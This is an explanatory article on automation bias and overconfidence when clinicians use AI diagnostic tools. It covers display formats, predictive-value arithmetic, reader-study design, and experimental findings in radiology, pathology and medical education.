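# Automation bias and overconfidence when clinicians use AI diagnostic displays and text

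## How AI diagnoses are shown to clinicians

Automation bias in medicine is a clinician's tendency to accept automated output in place of their own checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Overconfidence, a separate fault, is being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants. Both matter more as diagnostic software spreads. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a company release about a study by Golshani and Joseph, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) public list of AI-enabled medical devices held 1,430 authorisation records up to December 2025. The agency issued 331 of these authorisations in 2025, and its radiology panel reviewed 76.5% of the total. An authorisation is permission to sell a device, so the list is a poor guide to how many clinicians use one.

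*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist viewing a lung scan on which software has flagged a nodule, a small rounded spot, and given an 87% probability that it is malignant. A coloured overlay shows where on the image the algorithm focused. The radiologist realises that she cannot tell her patient why the software reached its conclusion.

Suppose a general physician receives the result instead. The physician ordered the scan for a stubborn cough, reads few scans in a year, and will not have a radiologist's report until tomorrow. A biopsy may put a healthy person through an invasive procedure, but waiting may give a cancer time to grow. The physician can look at the nodule, but general practice does not teach the skill needed to judge it, and that skill is the main way to catch a mistake by the software. How much the physician relies on the 87%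 may then depend partly on how the screen presents it.

### Five forms of display

The simplest display is a label with a score. DermaSensor, a handheld device for primary care, takes five spectral recordings of a suspicious skin lesion and displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". A positive result comes with a number from 1 to 10, which Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA device records, describes as a measure of similarity to signals from malignant lesions. In June 2026 the device, which already had FDA authorisation, received the CE mark it needs for sale in the European Union (Alexander, 2026, *Dermasensor receives CE mark for skin cancer detection device*). Some radiologists want scores of this kind to be standard. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, argued in Knowable Magazine that software should report a confidence estimate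 for each case instead of only a yes or no, because no radiologist can know the details of many AI systems at once.

Other software draws on the image itself. BoneView, made by the French company Gleamer, looks for fractures on X-rays and puts a dotted box around doubtful or subtle ones and a solid box around definite ones. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), allows National Health Service urgent care centres in England to use BoneView and three competitors for two years from January 2025, on condition that the makers gather evidence during that time. The American imaging company RadNet bought Gleamer in March 2026 and reported that Gleamer had more than 700 customer contracts in 44 countries (RadNet, 2026).

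A box marks where the software has located a finding, whereas a heatmap, the overlay in Ankolekar's case, is meant to show which parts of the image influenced the model. Ankolekar points out that a heatmap doesn't show how the model interpreted those parts.

A coloured 3D model is further removed from the original scan. Heartflow's software builds a model of a patient's heart arteries from a CT scan by segmentation, which divides the scan into labelled structures. Its plaque display, which the FDA cleared in 2025, colour-codes the type, volume and distribution of the deposits that narrow the arteries, according to Fierce Biotech's *Heartflow's updated coronary plaque analysis AI nets FDA clearance, more payer coverage*. Heartflow (2026) reported that more than 1,800 institutions had adopted its technology by October 2026.

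Dashboards of risk scores don't require an image. A hospital that runs several risk models ends up with a screen of scores, often for a whole ward. Bayesian Health's software estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the patient's complaint on arrival at the emergency department, laboratory measurements, vital signs, procedures and medications. It then places a flag such as "sepsis risk high" in the electronic record, as Healthcare Dive reported. The FDA cleared the software in 2026. By Bayesian Health's account, other cleared sepsis products start work only after a clinician suspects the condition, while this one monitors patients continuously. With continuous monitoring, clinicians can mistake a patient without a flag for one whom somebody has checked.

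Finally, some systems generate report text. Older systems highlight a spot for a radiologist to review and write up, while the newer models process the entire image and draft many of the findings (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). As of late 2026, the leading American examples are not yet on the market. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, had received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation, a status that speeds up review but does not permit sale. Harrison.ai received the same designation in November for software that also uses earlier scans, past reports and the patient's history. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company describes the software as investigational and notes that only 16% of designated devices have gained marketing authorisation. In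 Europe, by contrast, a2z Radiology AI obtained EU certification in November 2026 for a2z-Drafter, which detects 182 kinds of finding on CT scans and supplies a structured list from which a hospital's reporting system can prepare a draft.

### Specialists, non-specialists and lay users

BoneView shows the same box to every user. Innolitics lists radiologists among the intended users, along with clinicians in orthopaedics, emergency medicine, urgent care and primary care. These users differ a good deal in how well they can assess what a dotted box marks. A specialist has trained in the task and can look inside the box and form an opinion. A non-specialist is a clinician, however senior, working outside the specialty that the task requires, such as a cardiologist examining a mole. Lay users have no medical training, like Ankolekar's patient, who wants to know why the computer's output indicates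 cancer.

In urgent care, non-specialists (nurses, advanced practitioners or doctors) often have to interpret an X-ray and treat the patient before a radiologist or reporting radiographer issues the definitive report. NICE recommends that this report come before the patient goes home, but the clinical experts it consulted described delays of days to weeks. NICE nonetheless rates the clinical risk of software that detects fractures as low, reasoning that professionals still make the treatment decisions and that the software does not replace the definitive review.

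That reasoning depends on the later review, which other settings may lack. When a general physician uses DermaSensor and refers the patient after a positive result, a dermatologist will look at the lesion and can catch a false alarm. If the result is "Monitor", perhaps nobody will look at the lesion again for months, which leaves only the general physician to catch a miss at the first visit.

### What a flag is worth

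Three quantities describe how well a yes-or-no test performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. A general physician needs the positive predictive value because they start from a flag and want to know whether the patient has the disease.

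Developers can trade sensitivity against specificity by moving the threshold at which the software flags a finding. BoneView uses two thresholds. According to Innolitics' record of BoneView's first clearance, the software draws a dotted box at a high-sensitivity threshold, to avoid missing subtle fractures, and a solid box at a high-specificity threshold, so that users can be confident a fracture is present.

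Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, the share of patients tested who have the disease. For example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be used on 10,000 people, 1% of whom are ill.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No flag | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test catches 90 of the 100 sick people. It also flags 990 healthy ones, because 10% of a very large group is a large number. Only 90 of the 1,080 flags are correct, or about 8%. In general:

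positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the same test, half of the flags are correct at 10% prevalence and nine in ten are correct at 50%. A physician who hears that a product is "90% accurate" and assumes each flag is 90% likely to be right overestimates that chance more than tenfold at 1% prevalence, even without misreading anything on the image. The absence of a flag is much more reliable at that prevalence, since only 10 of the 8,920 unflagged people are ill.

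Scores can be misread in a similar way. DermaSensor's brochure (2026) gives the likelihood of cancer as 6% for a lesion that scores 1 and 61% for one that scores 10. About four in ten lesions that score 10 are therefore benign, though a hurried reader could take that score for near-certainty. The device displays "Investigate Further" even for a score of 1, when about 94% of lesions are harmless, which is defensible because a missed melanoma can kill. These percentages also depend on how common cancer was among the lesions tested, and they would be lower in a practice that sees less of it. Similarly, if the developers tuned the 87% on the lung scan using patients from a cancer centre, it may be too high for people who visit a general practice with a cough.

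### How a reader study works

Most of what researchers know about clinicians' reliance on AI comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians, called readers, judge a fixed set of cases with and without an aid. The experimenters choose cases whose true diagnosis they can establish by a better method, such as biopsy, follow-up or the agreement of senior experts. The readers record a diagnosis for each case, and often their confidence and the time they took. These studies vary widely in size. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes one in which 30 radiologists and residents read 120 chest X-rays, and another in which 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 prostate scans.

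In a crossover design, every reader judges the same cases with and without the AI's output. Readers differ greatly in skill, and comparing each reader with themselves removes most of that variation, so a fairly small study can detect a modest effect. However, a radiologist who sees an odd-looking nodule on Monday with the software's box around it may recognise it on Tuesday without the box. Experimenters therefore separate the two sessions by a washout period, often four weeks or more, and have half of the readers start with the aid and half without. Even after the washout, a reader who learned from the software to look behind the collarbone may keep doing so, which would inflate the unaided results.

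A between-group design prevents carryover by randomly assigning each reader to only one condition, such as AI or no AI, or a heatmap or a plain label, so nobody sees a case twice. But readers in different groups also differ in skill, so experimenters need many more of them to separate the effect of the condition from those differences. Busy specialists are hard to recruit in such numbers, which is one reason some experiments use students or lay users instead.

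Neither design reveals much about automation bias unless the software is sometimes wrong, and good software rarely is. With a 5% error rate and 60 cases, each reader would see only three mistakes. Experimenters therefore plant errors by deliberately inserting wrong advice. For example, they might put a box on healthy bone to see whether readers accept it, or leave out the box over a real fracture to see whether readers miss the fracture.

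Planting many errors in a study can make clinicians look more vigilant than they are at work. Those who see a wrong answer in every third case soon learn to distrust the tool, and they may then check it more closely than they would check a product that had been right all month.

The measured effect of AI on average accuracy also depends on how often its advice is wrong. For example, readers might be right in 80% of cases alone, 90% when the advice is correct and 50% when it is wrong. If 10% of the advice is wrong, their average with AI is 86%, and the tool seems to help. If 40% is wrong, the average drops to 74%, and the tool seems to do harm, even though the readers respond to the advice in the same way. A useful reader study therefore reports accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice, along with the share of each.

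The proportion of patients who have the disease also affects how much clinicians should trust an AI flag. In the chest X-ray study, 60 of the 120 images contained a malignant nodule, a far higher proportion than a general physician would see. Researchers enrich their case sets like this because a realistic set would need thousands of normal images to include a few dozen cancers. Software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right in nine out of ten flags on such a set, but in only about one out of twelve at 1% prevalence. Readers who reasonably trust the flags in the experiment could therefore be making a serious mistake if they trusted them as much in the clinic.

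## Automation bias: following wrong advice and missing what was not flagged

### From the cockpit to the clinic

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term for the habit of relying on automated cockpit aids instead of looking for information oneself. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, without first checking it against the other instruments, as pilots should. Acting on wrong automated advice in this way is called an error of commission. A pilot might also overlook a real fire because no warning came on, which is an error of omission, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

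In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research and attributed much of the bias to attention, because people who trust an aid look less at everything else. Goddard and colleagues systematically reviewed the medical evidence in 2012. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stuck on Suggestions* that most of that evidence concerned yes-or-no decisions that did not depend on images, such as whether to prescribe a drug. They also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) for the estimate that wrong advice from decision-support software raises the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a physician who errs in 20 of 100 difficult cases when working alone would err in about 25 after wrong advice.

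Fracture-detection software in an urgent care centre can lead to both kinds of error. Suppose the software draws a dotted box over a child's growth plate, the normal gap near the end of a growing bone. A nurse who puts the healthy wrist in a cast because of the box makes an error of commission. The next patient has a hairline crack in a small wrist bone, which the software doesn't mark. If the nurse would normally have searched the X-ray and found the crack, but only glances at it because nothing is marked and sends the patient home, that is an error of omission.

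### Complacency, anchoring and confirmation bias

Automation bias, which means giving a system's output too much weight, resembles complacency, which means too little monitoring of a system that usually works. The two overlap, since a radiologist who has stopped watching will also miss what the software misses. But a physician who isn't complacent can still show automation bias, for example by studying a lung nodule for ten minutes, finding nothing suspicious, and referring the patient for a biopsy anyway because the screen gives an 87% probability of cancer.

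Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. A physician who would have put the nodule's risk at 30% might see the software's estimate of 87%, decide it is too high, and settle on 65%, which is still more than halfway to the software's figure. Rosbach and colleagues treat this kind of anchoring as part of automation bias.

Confirmation bias starts from the clinician's own belief. A physician who already suspects cancer might notice a nodule's ragged edge and overlook an older scan in which the nodule looked the same. Software can reinforce this bias when its output matches the physician's suspicion, but it can also interrupt the bias when its output contradicts that suspicion.

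In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026). Some radiologists are more suspicious of AI than of colleagues. In an experiment described in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists gave the second opinion on mammograms (breast X-rays) that another radiologist or a commercial AI had already read. The odds that they would overturn a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Their suspicion did not fully make up for the AI's false alarms, and final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first.

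### Counting changed judgements

A wrong decision after wrong advice does not prove automation bias, because the clinician might have made the same mistake alone. Goddard and colleagues therefore proposed comparing a clinician's judgements of the same case without and with the software. Researchers count a negative consultation when the clinician is right alone but wrong after wrong advice, and a positive consultation when the clinician is wrong alone but right after correct advice.

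Suppose a physician judges 100 X-rays alone and gets 80 right. The software gets 90 right, though not all the same ones. The physician then judges the X-rays again with the software's advice:

| Physician alone | Software | Cases | Physician right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 74 | 74 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 89 |

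The advice corrects 12 errors and causes three new ones, so the physician ends up with 89 right answers, nine more than before. The three new errors are 3% of all cases, 50% of the six cases in which wrong advice could have turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 27% of the 11 errors that remain. An author could make the same result look reassuring or alarming by choosing to report the 3% or the 50%.

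The physician also rejected four corrections that would have helped. A count of negative consultations leaves these out, although they come from the opposite of automation bias. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, calls this fault algorithmic aversion.

Even with both counts, it matters which cases changed. Twelve corrected toe fractures would not make up for three missed fractures of the spine.

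Another complication is that the two judgements in most reader studies are weeks apart, and a physician may change their mind about a borderline X-ray in that time for no particular reason. If the software happened to give wrong advice on that X-ray, the change counts as a negative consultation.

### A run of correct suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The experimenters had actually chosen these ratings, making the first 10 correct and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

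When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. On the 12 mammograms where the suggestion was deliberately wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would mean calling back more healthy women for tests.

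These figures compare mammograms with correct AI suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, not readings with and without AI. The gap of up to 60 percentage points therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from correct ones, and it overstates the harm if readers would have rated fewer than 80% of mammograms correctly on their own.

The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to think it was much more accurate than it turned out to be. Its accuracy then fell without warning to 70% on the later mammograms. A system with that accuracy would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028). Some of the radiologists' deference was therefore a reasonable response to misleading evidence. It became automation bias when they kept trusting the system despite what they could see on the mammograms.

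The jump is artificial, but something similar could happen in a hospital if software that had worked well for months began to fail after the hospital bought a new scanner. Health Imaging quotes Dratsch and colleagues' concern that radiologists who have come to rely on an AI could "start mindlessly following" its results.

Sánchez considers the experiment the clearest available estimate of automation bias but warns against applying its numbers to practice. The AI was simulated, no patient's care depended on the answers, and the error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of software in clinical use. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can follow bad advice, though not how often they do so at work. Wrong advice is rarer there, but radiologists may also have less reason to expect it.

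### Corrections and new errors in the same readers

Another experiment from 2023 used a real AI system and reports both counts. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked 200 knee MRI scans for ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament, once with AI and once without, after a 14-day washout. The researchers first showed the clinicians examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the system completely.

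The clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. Orthopaedic doctors without training in sports medicine improved most, from 79.0% to 95.5%, while sports medicine specialists went from 96.5% to 98.2%. Over 8,000 readings, the clinicians corrected 833 errors after correct advice and changed 132 right answers to wrong ones after wrong advice. Those 132 errors made up 45.5% of the 290 they made with AI.

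The clinicians made about 1,000 errors without AI, and most of these disappeared when they used it, so the 45.5% share linked to automation bias does not mean that the system did nearly as much harm as good. If the software had corrected even more of the clinicians' own errors, that share would have been higher, with no more patients misdiagnosed.

The published proportions also let us calculate how clinicians responded when the AI contradicted them. When they had been wrong alone and the AI was right, they gave the right answer with AI about 97% of the time. When they had been right alone and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer about 24% of the time. So they could often tell good advice from bad, and with the AI they were more accurate than the AI alone, which was right on about 91% of readings. But on the scans the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell from about 77% without AI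 to 67% with it.

Some of the 132 changes were probably chance. In roughly 60 readings, a clinician was wrong alone and right in the AI round even though the AI's diagnosis was wrong. The advice can hardly have supplied those right answers, so they give some idea of how often clinicians changed their minds regardless of the advice. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. One said that its mistakes were obvious. Clinicians who don't notice the effect have no reason to guard against it, and the researchers concluded that training should emphasize the risk of accepting wrong advice more. Because their own warnings had not been enough, they also proposed withholding the AI's riskiest output.

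Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) studied false alarms in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. They gave nine radiologists 20 scans of brain arteries. Commercial software had marked possible aneurysms, which are bulges that can burst. In half of the scans at least one mark was wrong, usually because it was on a normal loop or branch. As in the mammography experiment, the researchers first built up trust, here by showing the radiologists five cases that the software had got right. They also told the radiologists to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

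The three least experienced readers, residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, changed their ratings most. They rated 19 of 30 falsely marked spots as certainly normal without AI, but only 7 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the spots with AI, up from 9 without it. The three most experienced readers rated 19 of 30 spots as certainly normal both with and without AI. Across all readers, most of the ratings that rose with AI were for spots the same reader had confidently called normal without it, so the marks affected more than just doubtful cases.

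The AI also helped the residents find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% when they worked alone. Their specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.66, though with so few cases that drop could be chance. Many doctors would accept more false alarms to miss fewer aneurysms, because a burst aneurysm can kill, while an unnecessary MRI mostly takes time and money and causes worry. The trade-off looks worse if a false alarm leads to an invasive test, but the residents recommended that kind of test only once in either condition.

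Very experienced radiologists did badly in the mammography experiment, so this study is not enough to conclude that expertise protects against automation bias. The tasks may explain some of the difference between the two results. An expert can look at a marked artery and recognise a normal loop, but neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to separate, which leaves more room for a suggestion to determine which one the reader picks. Kim and colleagues could also have missed a modest effect among the experts, because each group had only three readers.

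A clinician may follow a false mark without believing it. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up a marked spot even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. Researchers who record only the recommendation would count this as automation bias, even though the mark had not changed the doctor's judgement.

### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues studied the same question in pathology, where specialists examine tissue under a microscope. They asked 28 professionals, nearly all of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories use this estimate to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for genetic testing. If the estimate is too high, the test may miss a mutation that should guide treatment. The participants first worked alone and then,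 at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one common form of DNA sequencing. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations and 29 were positive ones. The rate of negative consultations was within the range of 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues had found in other specialties.

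By this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, yet the estimates became more accurate on average. Without the countdown, the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. The results differ because this measure includes only changes that cross a threshold. If a sample contains 30% tumour cells, a pathologist who moves from 27% to 24% has gone from correct to incorrect by shifting only three points. If a sample contains 60%, a pathologist who moves from 80% to 65% is much closer to the truth, but the improvement is not counted because both estimates are on the correct side of the threshold.

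The balance was also worse than in the knee MRI study because the AI was less accurate. The knee system was right about nine times in ten, while the pathology system was highly accurate on only about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, since most of them came from collections it had not been trained on. Rosbach and colleagues chose it to see how people respond to a real system's mistakes.

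Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280 estimates in each condition. They were on average 27.8 points from the truth under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. With so few cases and a wide spread in both groups, this difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not test it.

They had better evidence that people in a hurry lean more on the software. For numerical judgements, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards advice:

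weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the AI's. It is 0 if they ignore the AI and 1 if they copy its estimate. A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always falls between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

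A weight of about half is sensible when the adviser is independent and as good as you are. But the pathologists also moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor, although by less. Pathologists with more years of experience relied on the AI somewhat less.

A ten-second countdown also doesn't closely reproduce the pressure of a busy day. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists usually feel pressed by the number of cases waiting, which might tire them or tempt them to skip the check altogether. Their experiment can't show what happens after a pathologist has reviewed many slides.

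### Missing what the software leaves unmarked

These experiments all deal mainly with wrong advice shown on the screen. Several radiologists in the aneurysm study assumed that the makers had tuned the software to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might miss. Some also said that having the software encourages complacency. The study focused on false alarms, so it did not test whether their trust was justified.

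Breast screening has faced this problem for longer than most fields. In the late 1990s, radiologists began using computer-aided detection, software that marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancer. They were supposed to read the whole mammogram before turning on the marks, so that the software could only add to what they had found. But a radiologist who searched less carefully because the marks would follow, or who looked at the marks first, could miss a cancer that the software had also missed.

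Modern AI finds far more cancers than those early products, but the risk remains. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammogram examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

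A radiologist can miss a cancer by looking at it and judging it harmless, or by hardly looking at it. The shorter gaze recorded by the eye tracking suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on attention. The readers handled false alarms much better, keeping good specificity when the AI marked something harmless (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). A mark gives the reader a particular spot to check, but checking an unmarked image requires searching all of it, which is the work the software was meant to reduce.

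Prompts can also redirect attention usefully. In a separate eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, AI support improved breast cancer detection and led radiologists to focus more on suspicious areas, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reported that the researchers said this might raise concerns about automation bias. When the AI has missed a cancer, radiologists who focus on the marked areas may look less closely at the area that contains it.

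Taib and colleagues had only ten readers and deliberately included many AI errors, so a screening programme should not expect a drop of 32 points across all its cancers. If an AI missed 10 of every 100 cancers, readers working alone might find seven of those ten, while readers using the AI might find four. The programme would miss three more cancers in that group, but it could still find more cancers overall if the AI helped readers find more than three extra among the other 90.

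The best evidence on that balance comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. The rate of cancers found between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be chance. If the AI-supported readers had been overlooking many cancers that the AI had not flagged, more women in their group should have developed symptoms before their next screening. Some readers may still have missed unflagged cancers that they would have found alone, but too few to raise the overall rate of missed cancers noticeably.

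## Overconfidence: when certainty rises more than accuracy

Counting changed judgements misses cases where a clinician keeps the same diagnosis after seeing the AI's output but feels surer of it. The extra certainty can still affect the patient, because a physician who is 95% sure that a wrist isn't broken is less likely to order another X-ray or ask a colleague than one who is 70% sure.

### Measuring the gap

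Researchers can measure overconfidence by asking for a probability with each diagnosis and comparing the average with the results:

overconfidence = mean stated confidence − share of judgements that are correct

Suppose a physician judges 100 X-rays alone, gets 70 right and states an average confidence of 70%. The physician is well calibrated on average, meaning that stated confidence matches the share of correct judgements. With AI, the physician gets 76 right, six more than before, but average confidence rises to 85%, nine points above accuracy. If the physician used to send doubtful X-rays to a radiologist and now sends fewer, some of the 24 remaining errors may escape that check.

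The overall figure can hide a much larger gap on the cases that the AI got wrong. Suppose the AI was right on 80 of these X-rays and wrong on 20, and the physician was equally confident in both groups:

| | X-rays | Physician right | Share right | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 80 | 70 | 87.5% | 85% | −2.5 points |
| AI wrong | 20 | 6 | 30% | 85% | +55 points |
| All | 100 | 76 | 76% | 85% | +9 points |

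If the physician's confidence had averaged 76% in both groups, the overall gap would be zero, but the physician would still be 46 points overconfident on the X-rays that the AI misread. Researchers therefore need to compute calibration separately for those cases.

Some overconfidence is unavoidable when the AI is wrong, because physicians don't know which advice is wrong and it is sensible to give weight to a system that is usually right. To show that a display increases overconfidence, researchers need a comparison, such as physicians' confidence on the same cases without AI or with the same advice presented differently.

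Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 medical students in China 15 prescribing problems, each with five possible drugs. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs before and after seeing a recommendation from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that was right about 73% of the time. A payment rule rewarded them for stating their true beliefs. Half of the students also saw the model's reasons.

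When the recommendation was wrong, the students who saw reasons for it were 4.9 points less accurate than those who didn't. They were also more certain (0.886 versus 0.840, where 1 is complete certainty). Across all cases, though, seeing reasons raised accuracy by 3.3 points, so the overall average alone would not have shown the problem.

### Confidence after misleading explanations

Many studies ask for a confidence rating, such as 1 to 5, instead of a probability. Researchers can't directly compare such a rating with the percentage of correct answers, but they can still check whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

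Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, did this with 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. They randomly assigned the students to three groups of 37, and all of them answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American licensing exam. One group had no explanations, one had correct AI explanations, and one had explanations that sounded plausible but led to a wrong answer. Solan (2026) gives the results in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, based on an early, unedited version of the paper:

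| Explanations | Correct answers | Mean confidence (3-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 |

Correct and misleading explanations raised the students' confidence by about the same amount. Students who read correct explanations were still more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those who read misleading explanations were about equally confident in both. They could therefore no longer use their own doubts to decide which answers to check.

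The misleading explanations also steered students towards particular errors. Among students who saw them, 70% of wrong answers were the option the explanation supported, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. The first group therefore followed the bad advice in roughly 64% of all their answers.

Correct explanations barely helped, which is puzzling because students who followed them as readily as the misleading ones would have scored above 60%. The editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) suggests that fluent, ready-made answers may leave learners with shallower knowledge, but that wouldn't explain this result, because a student doesn't need deep knowledge to copy an answer. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed to one option more plainly than the correct ones did. The questions were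 also far too hard for these students. With five options per question, which is common in such exams, guessing would produce about 20% correct. The trial therefore offers better evidence about how explanations affect a novice's confidence than about how much they would help or harm a practising physician.

Confidence doesn't always rise after wrong advice. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants diagnosing genetic syndromes from facial images became slightly less confident, on average, after a wrong AI prediction and more confident after a correct one, though the estimates were imprecise. But in dermatology experiments, written explanations made non-experts more confident even when the model was wrong, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Few such results are available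 to compare. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) notes that diagnostic confidence was among the least often measured outcomes in studies of language models in medicine.

### Confidence, trust and reliance

Confidence in a diagnosis is a belief about one's own judgement. Trust is a belief about the system, for example that it is right nine times out of ten. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the system's advice or skipping a check because the system found nothing.

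In *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening* (2024), 25 of 47 Swedish breast radiologists said they would trust AI assessments of screening examinations to a high or fairly high degree. Their answers measure trust but not reliance, such as how often they would change a reading because of the AI. Trust can also be misplaced. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024), one group of physicians overestimated a system's accuracy by about 30%.

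Suppose a physician distrusts the AI and thinks it is right only 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The physician is 70% sure that a lung nodule is benign, and the AI agrees. This makes the physician more confident, but a count of changed judgements would show no reliance on the AI because the diagnosis stayed the same.

That increase can be reasonable, because agreement from even a weak source is some evidence. If the AI's mistakes are independent of the physician's, the new probability should be:

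(0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.78

The increase should be smaller if the same blurry image could fool both the physician and the AI. If the AI disagrees, the same reasoning should lower the physician's confidence to about 61%. A distrustful physician may dismiss the disagreements as more proof that the software is bad, while still finding the agreements reassuring. Over many such cases, the AI would agree 54% of the time, and the physician's average confidence would rise to about 74%. Accuracy would stay at 70% because the diagnoses would not change, so the AI could cause four points of overconfidence even though the physician distrusts it.

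### Residents reading mammograms

Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) recorded diagnoses and confidence separately in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. Ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months' experience in breast imaging assigned BI-RADS ratings to 223 breasts and scored their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they reviewed the same images with their first answers and the output of BreastView, an AI tool. They could revise the rating, the confidence score or both.

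The residents changed their confidence score in 19.2% of the 2,230 readings and their BI-RADS rating in 9.7%. The share of readings with a confidence score of 4 or 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. Exact agreement with the consensus of two experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These figures suggest that certainty rose much more than accuracy, but the residents improved more on whether to consider a biopsy, an important decision for patients. Doctors consider one when a breast is rated 4 or higher. Of the breasts that the experts rated that high, the residents did too for 72.0% at first and 82.3% with AI, with no increase in false alarms. Confidence scores aren't probabilities, so nobody can calculate how much of the added confidence this improvement justified. No residents reread the images without AI, so some of the increase may have come from looking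 a second time.

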